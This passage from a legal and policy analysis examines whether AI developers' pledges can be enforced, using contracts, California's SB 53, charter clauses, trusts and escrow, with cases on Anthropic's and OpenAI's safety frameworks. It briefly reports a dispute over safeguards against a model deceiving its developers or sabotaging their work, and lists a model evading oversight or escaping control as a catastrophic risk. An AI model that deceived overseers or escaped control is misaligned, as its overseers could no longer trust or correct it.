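The company may also break the contract and pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* describes the choice facing a developer about to earn enormous profits. It can keep the contract and certainly pay, or break it and face legal fees but only some chance of having to pay. Suppose tailored messages would bring the chatbot company $300 million a year in profit, and the convener has an even chance of winning in court. Agreed damages of $20 million a year would cost the company an expected $10 million a year. To make the breach unprofitable, the damages would have to exceed $600 million a year, which a Delaware court would probably reject as a penalty.

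A court order gives the company a stronger reason to comply than damages do, because defying it can bring escalating fines for contempt, which judges do not have to limit to the convener's loss. The convener should therefore seek an order as soon as the tester reports a breach and treat damages as a supplement. Its legal reserve must cover that case while the company is already earning money from the messages.

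## Public pledges and the law on misleading statements

A contract needs a second party. Suppose that instead of signing one, the chatbot company posts a pledge on its website: "We will hold an assembly on political persuasion every two years, and our chatbot will follow its decisions." American law does not generally require a company to keep a promise made to nobody in particular. The pledge has legal force only if it misleads people whom a statute protects, if somebody reasonably relies on it and is harmed as a result, or if a law such as California's SB 53 requires the company to follow its own published rules.

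| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law (section 5 of the FTC Act) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | The statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices | The statement was too vague to mislead anyone |
| State consumer law | The state's attorney general and, in many states, customers | A deceptive statement; customers must usually also show a loss | The statement was vague, or the customer lost nothing |
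| Securities fraud | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors who traded the shares | A false statement that matters to investors, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show reliance and loss | The statement was a mere aspiration |
| Promissory estoppel | A person who relied on the promise | A definite promise, reasonable reliance, and an injustice that only enforcement can prevent | The company had reserved the right to change its mind |

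### Statements to customers

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. If the chatbot company advertises that its product "follows rules set by the public" while ignoring those rules, the claim is false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because a company can make it sincerely and change its mind later. The FTC would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after deciding to break it.

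A company can usually withdraw a pledge openly, but perhaps not for customers who have already acted on it. Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme, had promised not to rent out its customers' personal information. It then rented the information out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old promise, and Gateway settled. Subscribers who had paid the chatbot company for a year in advance could make a similar complaint if it dropped its pledge after six months. Their case would be weaker if they could cancel and get a refund.

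A first offence under section 5 seldom leads to a fine. The FTC normally obtains an order against further deception, and can seek penalties if the company breaches it. Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises in 2012, the year it abolished its user votes. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

State law can cover statements outside ordinary advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let an activist sue Nike over press releases and letters that defended conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike had made these statements to help sell its products. Two years later, California voters barred people from bringing such cases unless they had lost money or property.

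Paying customers could still meet that requirement. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought working locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The court held that buyers who would not otherwise have bought them had lost money. A subscriber who chose the chatbot because the company promised to obey the public could make the same argument. Free users, members of the assembly and voters who received tailored messages would probably have no claim. California's attorney general does not need to show any loss, and can seek a court order and up to $2,500 for each violation.

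Florida is testing how far consumer law covers an AI company's statements about safety. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of deceptive marketing, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The complaint quotes the company's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which would be a weak basis for a case by itself because nobody can measure whether safety is "core". It also cites advertisements that told parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, and a court can compare those claims with what the product did.

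Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company misleads consumers if it tells them it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in that code, provided the breach is likely to affect what they buy. The directive explicitly requires the commitment to be firm and verifiable, and "not aspirational". The directive is written for codes that several traders adopt, so a joint pledge by AI developers would fit it better than one company's blog post.

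### Statements to investors

Once a company lists its shares, a pledge to the public may also mislead investors. But investors who sue for fraud must show that they lost money when the truth came out. If the chatbot company broke its pledge and earned $300 million from tailored messages, its share price might rise, and stockholders would then have no loss to claim. The SEC could still bring a case, because it does not have to prove that investors lost money.

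The company takes a greater risk if it repeats the pledge in the documents for its share sale. Buyers can sue over a false statement there without proving that the company knew it was false. A federal law that protects many predictions accompanied by suitable warnings does not apply to initial public offerings.

Companies usually argue in their defence that the statement only expressed an ideal. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding. In a 2017 case, investors sued Hewlett-Packard because its chief executive had broken the ethics code it promoted. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because a code of ethics describes how people ought to behave and does not guarantee that they will.

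Specific claims about safety are riskier than general ones. The SEC accused the Brazilian mining company Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports, before one collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. The chatbot company could safely write that it "values the public's voice", but not that it "has carried out every decision of its assemblies" if it had skipped one. A cautious lawyer will recommend the first statement, even though it is useless to an assembly.

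### Promises that people rely on

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if the other person gave nothing in return. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1992), two newspapers promised a source anonymity and then printed his name, and he lost his job as a result. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an award of $200,000.

A public pledge is harder to enforce this way than a promise to one person. General Motors obtained tax reductions from Ypsilanti, Michigan, for a car plant, and its managers spoke of keeping jobs there. When the company decided to move production to Texas, a judge ordered it to stay. A state appeals court reversed the order in 1993. It held that the managers had expressed the usual hopes of companies seeking tax reductions, and had made no promise.

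If the convener hired staff and invited members because of the pledge, it would have the best claim against the chatbot company. Delaware requires clear and convincing evidence for this kind of claim, called promissory estoppel, and a court might award only the money the convener had wasted. English law is less helpful, because a party there can generally use promissory estoppel only as a defense.

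### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to keep some of their promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and decisions to release a model.

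The law leaves the content of the safeguards largely to the company, so a developer that promises less has less to comply with.

Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a developer cannot use it as a defence for breaking its own framework. A court may, however, consider the severity of the breach when setting the penalty.

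The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law does not define what counts as a single violation. If breaking the framework brought a company $300 million, a court would have to count at least 300 violations for the penalties to cancel the gain. A court order would be more effective. SB 53 does not provide for one in these cases, but it preserves remedies under other laws, so the attorney general could seek one under the state's unfair competition law.

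The first public dispute depended on the wording of OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it a "high" cybersecurity risk under that policy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog, the Midas Project, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone for long periods. It believed the model could not, but admitted it had no definitive test for this. The Midas Project could not take the question to court, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

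New York and Illinois have also advanced laws on frontier AI safety, according to *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026).

#### Putting an assembly in the framework

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A promise to convene an assembly and act on its decision could be such a protocol, because under the law a framework should cover internal governance and the decision to release a model. No court has ruled on this. The promise would have to concern a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious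 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

| Question for the assembly | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May the company let anyone download a model that could help make a biological weapon? | Yes | It concerns a listed risk and a decision to release a model |
| When may AI agents do research inside the company without human supervision? | Yes | The framework must cover risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight |
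| How much risk of a major cyberattack is acceptable in return for a model's benefits? | Yes, if the answer is a measurable limit | It helps set the threshold for safeguards |
| May the chatbot write tailored political messages? | No | A manipulated election is not one of the listed incidents |
| How should the chatbot respond to users in distress? | No | The harm usually affects one person at a time |

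The company could include its promise about political messages in the same document, but the attorney general would have trouble arguing that the promise was part of a framework for catastrophic risks. A clause on a subject that does fit might read: "The Company shall not allow the public to download a model that crosses the biological threshold in section 3 unless an Assembly has approved the release under Annex B." If the company released such a model without approval, it would have failed to comply with its own framework, and the state could prove this without showing that the model had harmed anyone.

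The company can escape its promise by changing the framework. As worded, SB 53 allows this and requires the company to publish the new version and its justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of a deleted promise only after the deletion. The framework should therefore provide that any change to the assembly clause needs an assembly's approval and takes effect 180 days after publication. A company that deleted the clause without following this procedure would arguably breach the framework still in force. But it might decide that deleting the clause was worth a $1 million penalty, so the clause works best alongside a charter provision or contract.

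### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known pledge in the industry was Anthropic's commitment to pause development and release if it could not put required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic made the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which linked levels of AI capability to those safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy and dropped the commitment, which had never been used.

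Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

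The new policy still contains conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but has not yet matched them itself. Anthropic also promises to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

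Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought, because since 2024 a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. They also report Anthropic's argument that the threat of a pause gave it a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous. They disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and was honest about what it would do. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding new reporting.

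In his critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also prefers an open change to a silent one, but he says Anthropic's change broke a promise that people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. On this account, Anthropic gained trust from a commitment it could rewrite whenever it chose.

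People who had relied on the pledge would have had little chance in court. Anthropic publicly announced the change, so regulators would have struggled to show that customers were misled afterwards. An employee who had turned down another job because of the pledge could try a claim of promissory estoppel, but the company would answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Any change to the new version requires the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no outsider can veto it. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by late May.

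SB 53 did not cover the pause commitment either. Weeks before dropping the commitment, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. In the same announcement, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not abandon their safety practices "quietly". Anthropic dropped the pause commitment publicly, but California would have had little to enforce under SB 53 even if the company had done so quietly.

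### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The older Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy. Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the old one and lists several promises that the new document omits.

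| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with critical capabilities | OpenAI stops developing it further | OpenAI does not release it unless safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The internal Safety Advisory Group | Determines whether models have crossed thresholds and safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations |
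| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Covered in some cases |

The framework's section on outside input uses the word "may" and mentions "other stakeholders", so OpenAI could consult an assembly under it but would not breach the framework by consulting nobody. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the framework. Material changes go to the nonprofit's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework does not require either to approve them.

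The new framework is broader than OpenAI's earlier practice in that it lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a risk. A year earlier, OpenAI had reportedly decided to stop testing models for this risk before release. But the framework sets no thresholds for it and relies mainly on monitoring after release, so it contains little that a regulator could enforce.

### Whether companies promise less when the law can enforce it

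Both companies put their more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and wrote a separate document to comply with the law. OpenAI did so three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking SB 53 by ignoring its own framework. This may be a sign that legal penalties make companies promise less.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is poor evidence that companies abandon pledges to avoid legal penalties, and competition explains the decision better. The commitment was not in the document that SB 53 enforces, so dropping it could not have spared the company a penalty. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that removed it, had also pushed for the change for about a year, starting well before SB 53 became law.

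OpenAI's case fits the theory more closely, but it has another explanation. A compliance document naturally uses the definitions in the laws it is written to satisfy, and those laws cover fewer risks and models than a company may want to address. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Not For Private Gain, though critical, offers some support for this, reporting that OpenAI paused some training and testing in the summer of 2026 when its Astra model approached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

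If the law were making OpenAI promise less overall, we would expect its voluntary policy to shrink too. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated that policy since April 2025, which is consistent with the company's explanation but could also mean it had neglected the policy. Evidence from two companies over a few months is too limited to settle the question. A better test would compare their promises with those of developers too small for SB 53 to cover, before and after the law took effect.

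The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that companies put less into the document a regulator can enforce than into the one they control. An assembly's supporters should expect the company's lawyers to offer to include the assembly in the voluntary policy rather than in the enforceable document.

Putting a pledge in a voluntary policy still has some value, because SB 53 bans false statements by a developer about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If the policy promised that an assembly would approve certain releases, and the company falsely announced that one had done so, the attorney general could sue. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as SB 53 defines it, and a company with similar wording could argue that its statement fell outside the law's definition. A pledge about an assembly should therefore expressly adopt that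 definition.

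## Testing a combined design against attempts to get out of it

The ratings in the table are for devices drafted by a careful lawyer. Only escrow is strong on every criterion, and it needs a contract to set its terms.

| Device | Who can undo it? | Who can sue? | What does a breach cost? | Is a breach visible? | Does it survive a listing or merger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Weak: officers can withdraw it in a day | Weak: mainly regulators and misled customers | Weak: usually bad publicity | Fair: critics can compare words with conduct | Weak: new owners can drop it |
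| Promise in an SB 53 framework | Weak: the company can rewrite it | Fair: only California's attorney general | Weak: at most $1 million per violation | Fair: the framework is public, but most tests are not | Fair: the law still applies, but a buyer can rewrite the promise |
| Public-benefit status | Weak: the board and a majority of votes | Weak: only fairly large stockholders | Weak: directors rarely pay | Weak: boards weigh interests in private | Fair: a listing leaves it intact, but a merger can end it |
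| Charter clause | Fair: stockholders, by a very high vote | Fair: stockholders and the state | Fair: a court can stop the conduct, but no payment is due | Fair: the clause is public, but sales may not be | Fair: it depends on the exact wording |
| Special share in a trust | Strong: nobody can without the trustee | Strong: the trustee has no profits to lose | Fair: a court can block the change, but no payment is due | Strong: votes and filings leave a record | Strong: if the company issues it before listing and it covers mergers |
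| Nonprofit parent | Fair: its directors may give up control | Fair: the attorney general and a few insiders | Fair: a court can remove directors | Weak: safety decisions stay private | Fair: the parent can agree to a sale |
| Contract with a convener | Fair: both parties together, unless an assembly must approve | Strong: the convener and named members | Fair: a court order, but small damages | Strong: an independent tester reports | Strong: the merged company inherits it |
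| Escrow under that contract | Strong: a neutral agent has the money | Strong: the company must prove it complied | Strong: the company loses the deposit, unless a court finds a penalty | Strong: the tester must certify each year | Strong: the money has already left the company |

The charter clause and the special share protect the text of the promise, but neither pays anyone to watch the company. A contract does, but it lasts only a fixed number of years and is easier to challenge as a limit on the board. Combining all three makes sense because an opponent would have to defeat each one.

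### A simple model of compliance

A company that cares only about money will follow an assembly's decision if:

*cost of complying < (probability of enforcement × penalty) + reputational loss + cost of exit*

The cost of exit is what the company spends on getting out, such as lawyers' fees and stockholder meetings. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assembly's ban on tailored political messages would cost the chatbot company $400 million a year in profit. Breaking the promise would cost it $50 million in lost goodwill and $10 million in exit costs.

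SB 53 does not cover political messages, so the first test uses a hypothetical law that does, with penalties capped at $1 million per violation. If a court counts one violation, a breach costs the company only $61 million even when enforcement is certain, so the company still sells the messages. The court would have to count more than 340 violations for obeying to be cheaper.

Now suppose the company has put $2 billion in escrow and loses all of it for a breach.

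| Probability of enforcement | Expected cost of a breach with a $1 million penalty | Expected cost of a breach with $2 billion in escrow | Does the escrow make the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60.1 million | $260 million | No |
| 17% | $60.2 million | $400 million | Break-even |
| 50% | $60.5 million | $1.06 billion | Yes |
| 90% | $60.9 million | $1.86 billion | Yes |

Suppose the tester has a 90% chance of catching the breach, the convener then has an 80% chance of pursuing it, and a court then has a 70% chance of upholding the forfeit. The overall probability of enforcement is about 50%, which is above the 17% needed. The 70% figure allows for the risk that a judge would call such a large deposit a penalty.

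If the convener is short of money and its chance of pursuing the case drops to 10%, the overall probability falls to about 6%, and the company gains by breaking its promise. The company could neutralise a $2 billion deposit by withholding a few million dollars from the convener.

The escrow is also weaker against a company that means to break the promise for good. If the ban has five years to run, the company would gain $2 billion by ignoring it throughout but could lose the deposit only once. The deposit would then deter the company only if enforcement were at least 97% likely to succeed. Adding a court order would make the deposit a much stronger deterrent. If successful enforcement also brought an order that stopped the sales after one year, the break-even probability would fall to about 54%.

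The formula's one serious flaw is that a company pays no penalty if it finds a lawful way out. If the founders could delete the ban from the charter for $60 million in fees and lost goodwill, they would do that and collect the deposit when the contract ended. The design therefore has to block cheap exits as well as punish a breach.

### One design with four parts

Suppose the chatbot company's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, as Anthropic's do. The company adopts four devices:

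- **A charter clause.** Article Nine forbids the company to offer tailored political messages in breach of an assembly's decision.
- **A special share.** Under Article Ten, the Deliberation Trust holds the single Class D share, and nobody can remove or weaken Article Nine without the trustee's consent.
- **A contract.** An independent convener runs an assembly every two years and hires the tester. The company pays for five years in advance and adds a legal reserve that the convener controls.
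- **A public compliance report.** The company states each year what it has done about every decision.

The contract could define the report like this:

> By 31 March each year the Company shall publish a report, certified by the Tester, that states (a) each Certified Decision and the date the Company carried it out; (b) how often the model wrote a forbidden message in the Tester's trials; (c) every suspension or legal exception, with reasons; (d) the money left in the Convener's accounts; and (e) any proposed transaction that could affect Article Nine.

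The design leaves out the $2 billion deposit, because a Delaware court might refuse to enforce it. It relies mainly on court orders, which take away the profit from a breach.

### Four attempts to escape

The times in this table are estimates.

| Attempt | Who notices | Who acts | Forum | Likely time | What remains of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board ignores a decision | The tester, within weeks | The trustee and the convener | Delaware Court of Chancery | One to three months for an urgent order, a year or more for a final judgment | All of it, though voters have already received some messages |
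| The founders amend the charter | The trustee, when the company asks for consent | The trustee, by refusing | The stockholder meeting, then the Court of Chancery if the company goes ahead | About a month in court | All of it |
| The company merges into a new one | The trustee and stockholders, from the notice of the meeting | The trustee | Court of Chancery | About a month, and before the merger closes | All of it if the court acts in time, otherwise the contract |
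| The company starves the convener | The convener, on the day a payment is late | The convener, using its reserve | Arbitration under the contract | Six months to two years | The existing ban, but with less testing and no new decisions |

#### The board ignores a decision

Suppose that 60 days after a ban, the tester finds that the chatbot still writes tailored messages in 35% of trials, when the assembly's limit is 1%. The trust document requires the trustee to sue, and the convener can bring its own claim under the contract. The directors can't invoke a fiduciary out in the contract, because Article Nine has none.

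The right to sue has to be explicit. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) notes that Unilever's merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to court orders against breaches. But the other side in the dispute controlled the company, and on 21 August 2026 a federal judge held that the independent directors in charge of its social mission could not sue on its behalf. He wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

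The judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, 21 months after the case began. The trustee and the convener avoid this problem because each would sue in its own name, the trustee as a stockholder and the convener as a party to the contract.

#### The founders amend the charter

With 50.1% of the votes, the founders can elect a board that will propose deleting Article Nine. To pass the amendment, they still need the trustee's consent and either 90% of the votes or an assembly's approval. They cannot lower the 90% requirement first without meeting it. If the company filed the amendment anyway, the trustee would ask the court to declare it invalid.

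A less obvious way out is to create more Class D shares and give them to a friend. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a class normally votes separately on any increase in the number of its own shares, but a charter can include a clause that removes that vote. Lawyers often add one to make it easier to issue ordinary stock. The chatbot company's charter should exclude Class D from any such clause.

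The founders could also try to persuade the next assembly to lift the ban. The design allows this, provided both sides can put their case to the members.

#### The company merges into a new one

The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter that required a two-thirds vote to "amend or repeal" certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed converting the company into a Nevada corporation with a different charter. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, so a majority was almost certain but two-thirds was not. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti (2024) ruled in *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc.* that a majority was enough, because the two-thirds requirement mentioned amendments but not conversions.

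He applied a doctrine called independent legal significance, which makes a step valid if one section of the corporation law allows it, even if another section would have prevented the same result. General wording in a charter may not prevent this. In a 1992 case, a class of stockholders had the right to vote on harmful changes made "by amendment" to the charter "or otherwise", and the court held that this did not cover a merger. If a charter was written before August 2022, the statute extends any restriction it places on mergers to conversions. A newer charter has to mention conversions to restrict them.

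Article Nine names mergers and conversions, so it would probably have stopped The Trade Desk's move. But its next phrase, "or other transaction", is the kind of general wording that failed in 1992. Fioravanti also describes a 1999 restructuring in which UPS placed a new parent company above the old one. The old charter stayed as it was, and a lock on amending it did not apply. The chatbot company could do the same and sell tailored messages through a sister company, because Article Nine covers only entities that the company controls. Paragraph 5 needs an addition:

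> "Other transaction" includes a consolidation, the creation of a parent company, and any sale or licence of a model for use in a Restricted Service, unless the successor, parent, buyer or licensee is bound by terms equivalent to this Article.

A trustee would have to sue quickly because courts are reluctant to undo a merger that has closed. The Trade Desk gave notice of its meeting on 3 October 2024, a stockholder sued the next day, and the court ruled on 6 November, eight days before the vote. The case moved quickly because both sides agreed that it raised only a question of law. On that schedule, a trustee that took a month to find a lawyer would have sued too late to get a ruling before the vote.

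If the merger did close, the surviving company would inherit the contract with the convener. The ban would then last for the rest of the contract's term, but without the charter's protection.

#### The company starves the convener

Ben & Jerry's also shows how this can happen. The company had been giving its charitable foundation about $5 million a year. Unilever stopped the payments in June 2025, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted "basic oversight" by its auditors. Unilever then spun off its ice-cream brands as a separate company, Magnum. Ben & Jerry's introduced retroactive nine-year term limits, which removed the chair and two other independent directors. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

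Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the directors can still pursue missed payments on their own behalf and challenge the new eligibility rules. The payments were fixed sums in a 2022 settlement, including $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's. Most of the claims about the board's broader authority failed. A convener should therefore ask for exact amounts on exact dates, and the contract should forbid retroactive changes to the rules on who may serve as convener, tester or trustee.

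The parent's demand for an audit was not unreasonable in itself, since anyone who pays for a service may want to know where the money goes. The chatbot company and the convener should choose an independent auditor in advance, and the company should have to keep paying during any dispute.

Cutting off the convener's funding would not lift the ban, because a decision stays in force until another assembly changes it, and the company could not get the ban relaxed. But once the testing money ran out, nobody could easily tell whether the company was still obeying the ban. The tester should therefore have its own account, and the trustee should be able to appoint a new tester if the convener cannot.

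### The price of strong locks

The design survives all four attempts, though starvation does lasting damage. The harder question is whether the company should want a lock this strong.

#### Mistakes that nobody can correct

An assembly may write a rule that turns out badly. Suppose false rumours spread among particular groups of voters, and a civic organisation wants the chatbot to write replies suited to each group. The ban on tailored messages might forbid this. If the next assembly is 18 months away, the company loses $600 million in profit and the voters go without the replies.

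Fried and Reiter warn more generally that "guardians", their term for people who can override investors but answer to nobody, may harm both the investors and their own mission. A year after the 2021 announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, Unilever gave the brand's Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there, the opposite of what the independent directors wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

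Two cases are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Unilever's share price fell sharply after the announcement, but the company had also reported disappointing results at about the same time. Still, the Ben & Jerry's case is a fair warning that guardians may be allowed to announce policies they don't have the power to carry out. The directors could declare a policy, but the parent ran the business and could sell the rights.

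An assembly with power over one product is less exposed to this danger. Its remit is narrow, Article Nine limits what the company can lawfully do, and new members take part each time, so no group can develop its own cause over 20 years. But investors cannot remove an assembly either, and the trustee and the convener stay in place.

#### Reluctant investors

Investors can estimate how much a known restriction reduces a company's value. Losing $400 million a year forever is equivalent to losing about $4 billion today, if future profits are discounted at 10% a year. That is about 0.3% of the value of a company worth $1.3 trillion, but 20% of the value of one worth $20 billion. Uncertainty about what later assemblies might decide would reduce the company's value further. A young company may therefore find the design much harder to afford, although it can also write the clause into its charter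 more easily than an established one.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount its stock. The company still completed its share sale in November, even though a trust elects most of its board. This shows investors will accept an unusual structure in a company growing very fast, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without that structure. Founders seem to have doubts too. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) notes that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati gave their new companies guardians after leaving OpenAI.

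Fried and Reiter argue that competitors without guardians will take up whatever profitable work a guarded company gives up. Political campaigns could buy their tailored messages elsewhere, so the chatbot company would lose the business and voters would gain little. This is a strong argument for a company to promise unilaterally only what would do some good even if no competitor followed, and to lobby for a law covering the rest.

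#### Capture of the body that holds the lock

A company that cannot escape its legal commitments may try to influence the trustee or the convener instead. It could offer the trustee other well-paid business or encourage the convener to hire its former employees. Activists who oppose the company could do the same. The trust document should bar the trustee and the convener's senior staff from working for the company, its competitors or political campaigns for two years before and after they serve. An assembly should also have the power to replace the trustee or the convener.

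Capturing whoever holds a power matters less when they have little discretion over its use. The Class D trustee has to follow the assembly, so a trustee friendly to the company could help it only by openly breaking the trust's rules.

### Making the lock easier to live with

#### Sunset clauses

Articles Nine and Ten could include a sunset clause, so that they expire after ten years unless an assembly votes to extend them. This would limit the damage from a bad design and let investors calculate their worst case. It would also reduce the company's incentive to break its promise. With one year left, breaking it would gain the company at most $400 million, compared with about $4 billion for escaping a permanent ban.

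The clause should pause the countdown to the articles' expiry whenever an assembly is overdue, and the articles should not expire until an assembly has met and had a chance to renew them. The company would then gain nothing by delaying an assembly.

#### Narrow pilots

The company could begin with one product in one country for two years, and let the assembly impose costs of up to $50 million a year. This pilot would show whether the members' rules are clear enough to test, whether the tester can measure compliance, and how long the company takes to carry out a decision. It would provide little evidence about whether the company would obey a decision costing $400 million, because cheaper decisions are easier to obey.

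#### Staged transfer

Anthropic transferred power to its trust in stages. Morley and colleagues say the company regarded the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". According to Fried and Reiter, the trust would gain its second board seat in May 2026 or once the company had raised $5 billion, whichever came first, and its third in May 2027 or at $6 billion. Anthropic raised the money well before those dates. Tying the stages to fundraising makes sense because a company's power tends to grow with its capital.

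The chatbot company could bind itself in three stages. For the first two years, the board would only have to give the assembly a reasoned response. For the next two, the assembly's rules would take effect unless two-thirds of the directors rejected them. From the fifth year, Article Nine would apply in full. The company should write all three stages into the charter at the start and have each begin automatically. If each stage needed a new vote, the company could stop at the first one.

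#### A stockholder override

Fried and Reiter prefer another safeguard, the stockholder override in Anthropic's 2023 design, which they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that the override makes the arrangement workable because guardians "don't want to be thrown out". Fried and Reiter accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

The second effect is more serious for an assembly, because the stockholders may profit from the forbidden product. A better version would let 75% of the stockholders call an early assembly, which would have to meet within six months and could suspend the rule while it deliberated. This would give investors a quick hearing while leaving the decision to the public.

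### A checklist for outsiders

A journalist, employee or investor can use these questions to judge a company that says the public's decisions bind it. If the company can remove the promise without anyone else's consent, or if nobody can sue the company for breaking it, the company is not bound, however good its other answers are.

1. **Where is the promise written?** A charter or signed contract can bind the company. A blog post, a model's constitution or a safety policy usually cannot.
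2. **Has the company published every document that affects it?** Fried and Reiter found that an early 2026 version of Anthropic's charter could require 61% of directors to approve certain matters. The trust's four directors out of seven made up only 57%, and the list of matters was in an unpublished agreement. By October the charter no longer contained that rule, as loops reports.
3. **What would count as a breach?** An outsider should be able to describe a test that the company could fail.
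4. **Who chooses the question, and what forces the company to ask it?** A company that controls both can avoid every subject that matters to its revenue.
5. **Who can change or remove the promise?** Add up the votes of the founders, employees and largest investors, and ask whether those people would profit from removing it.
6. **Does the protection name mergers, conversions, sales, licences and new parent companies?** If it mentions only amendments, a majority may be able to go around it.
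7. **Who can sue in their own name, and with whose money?** The right to advise or oversee a company does not include the right to take it to court.
8. **What would a breach cost, compared with a year of obeying?** Multiply any penalty by a realistic chance of enforcement, and check whether a court could order the company to stop.
9. **Who measures compliance?** The company should not choose the tests, pay for them one year at a time or decide whether to publish the results.
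10. **Who appoints and removes the people holding the lock?** Check whether the company can change the eligibility rules or stop their funding.
11. **When does the promise end?** It should not lapse because the company failed to convene an assembly.
12. **Has the company ever obeyed a decision that cost it a lot of money?** Until it has, the evidence that the promise works is only on paper.
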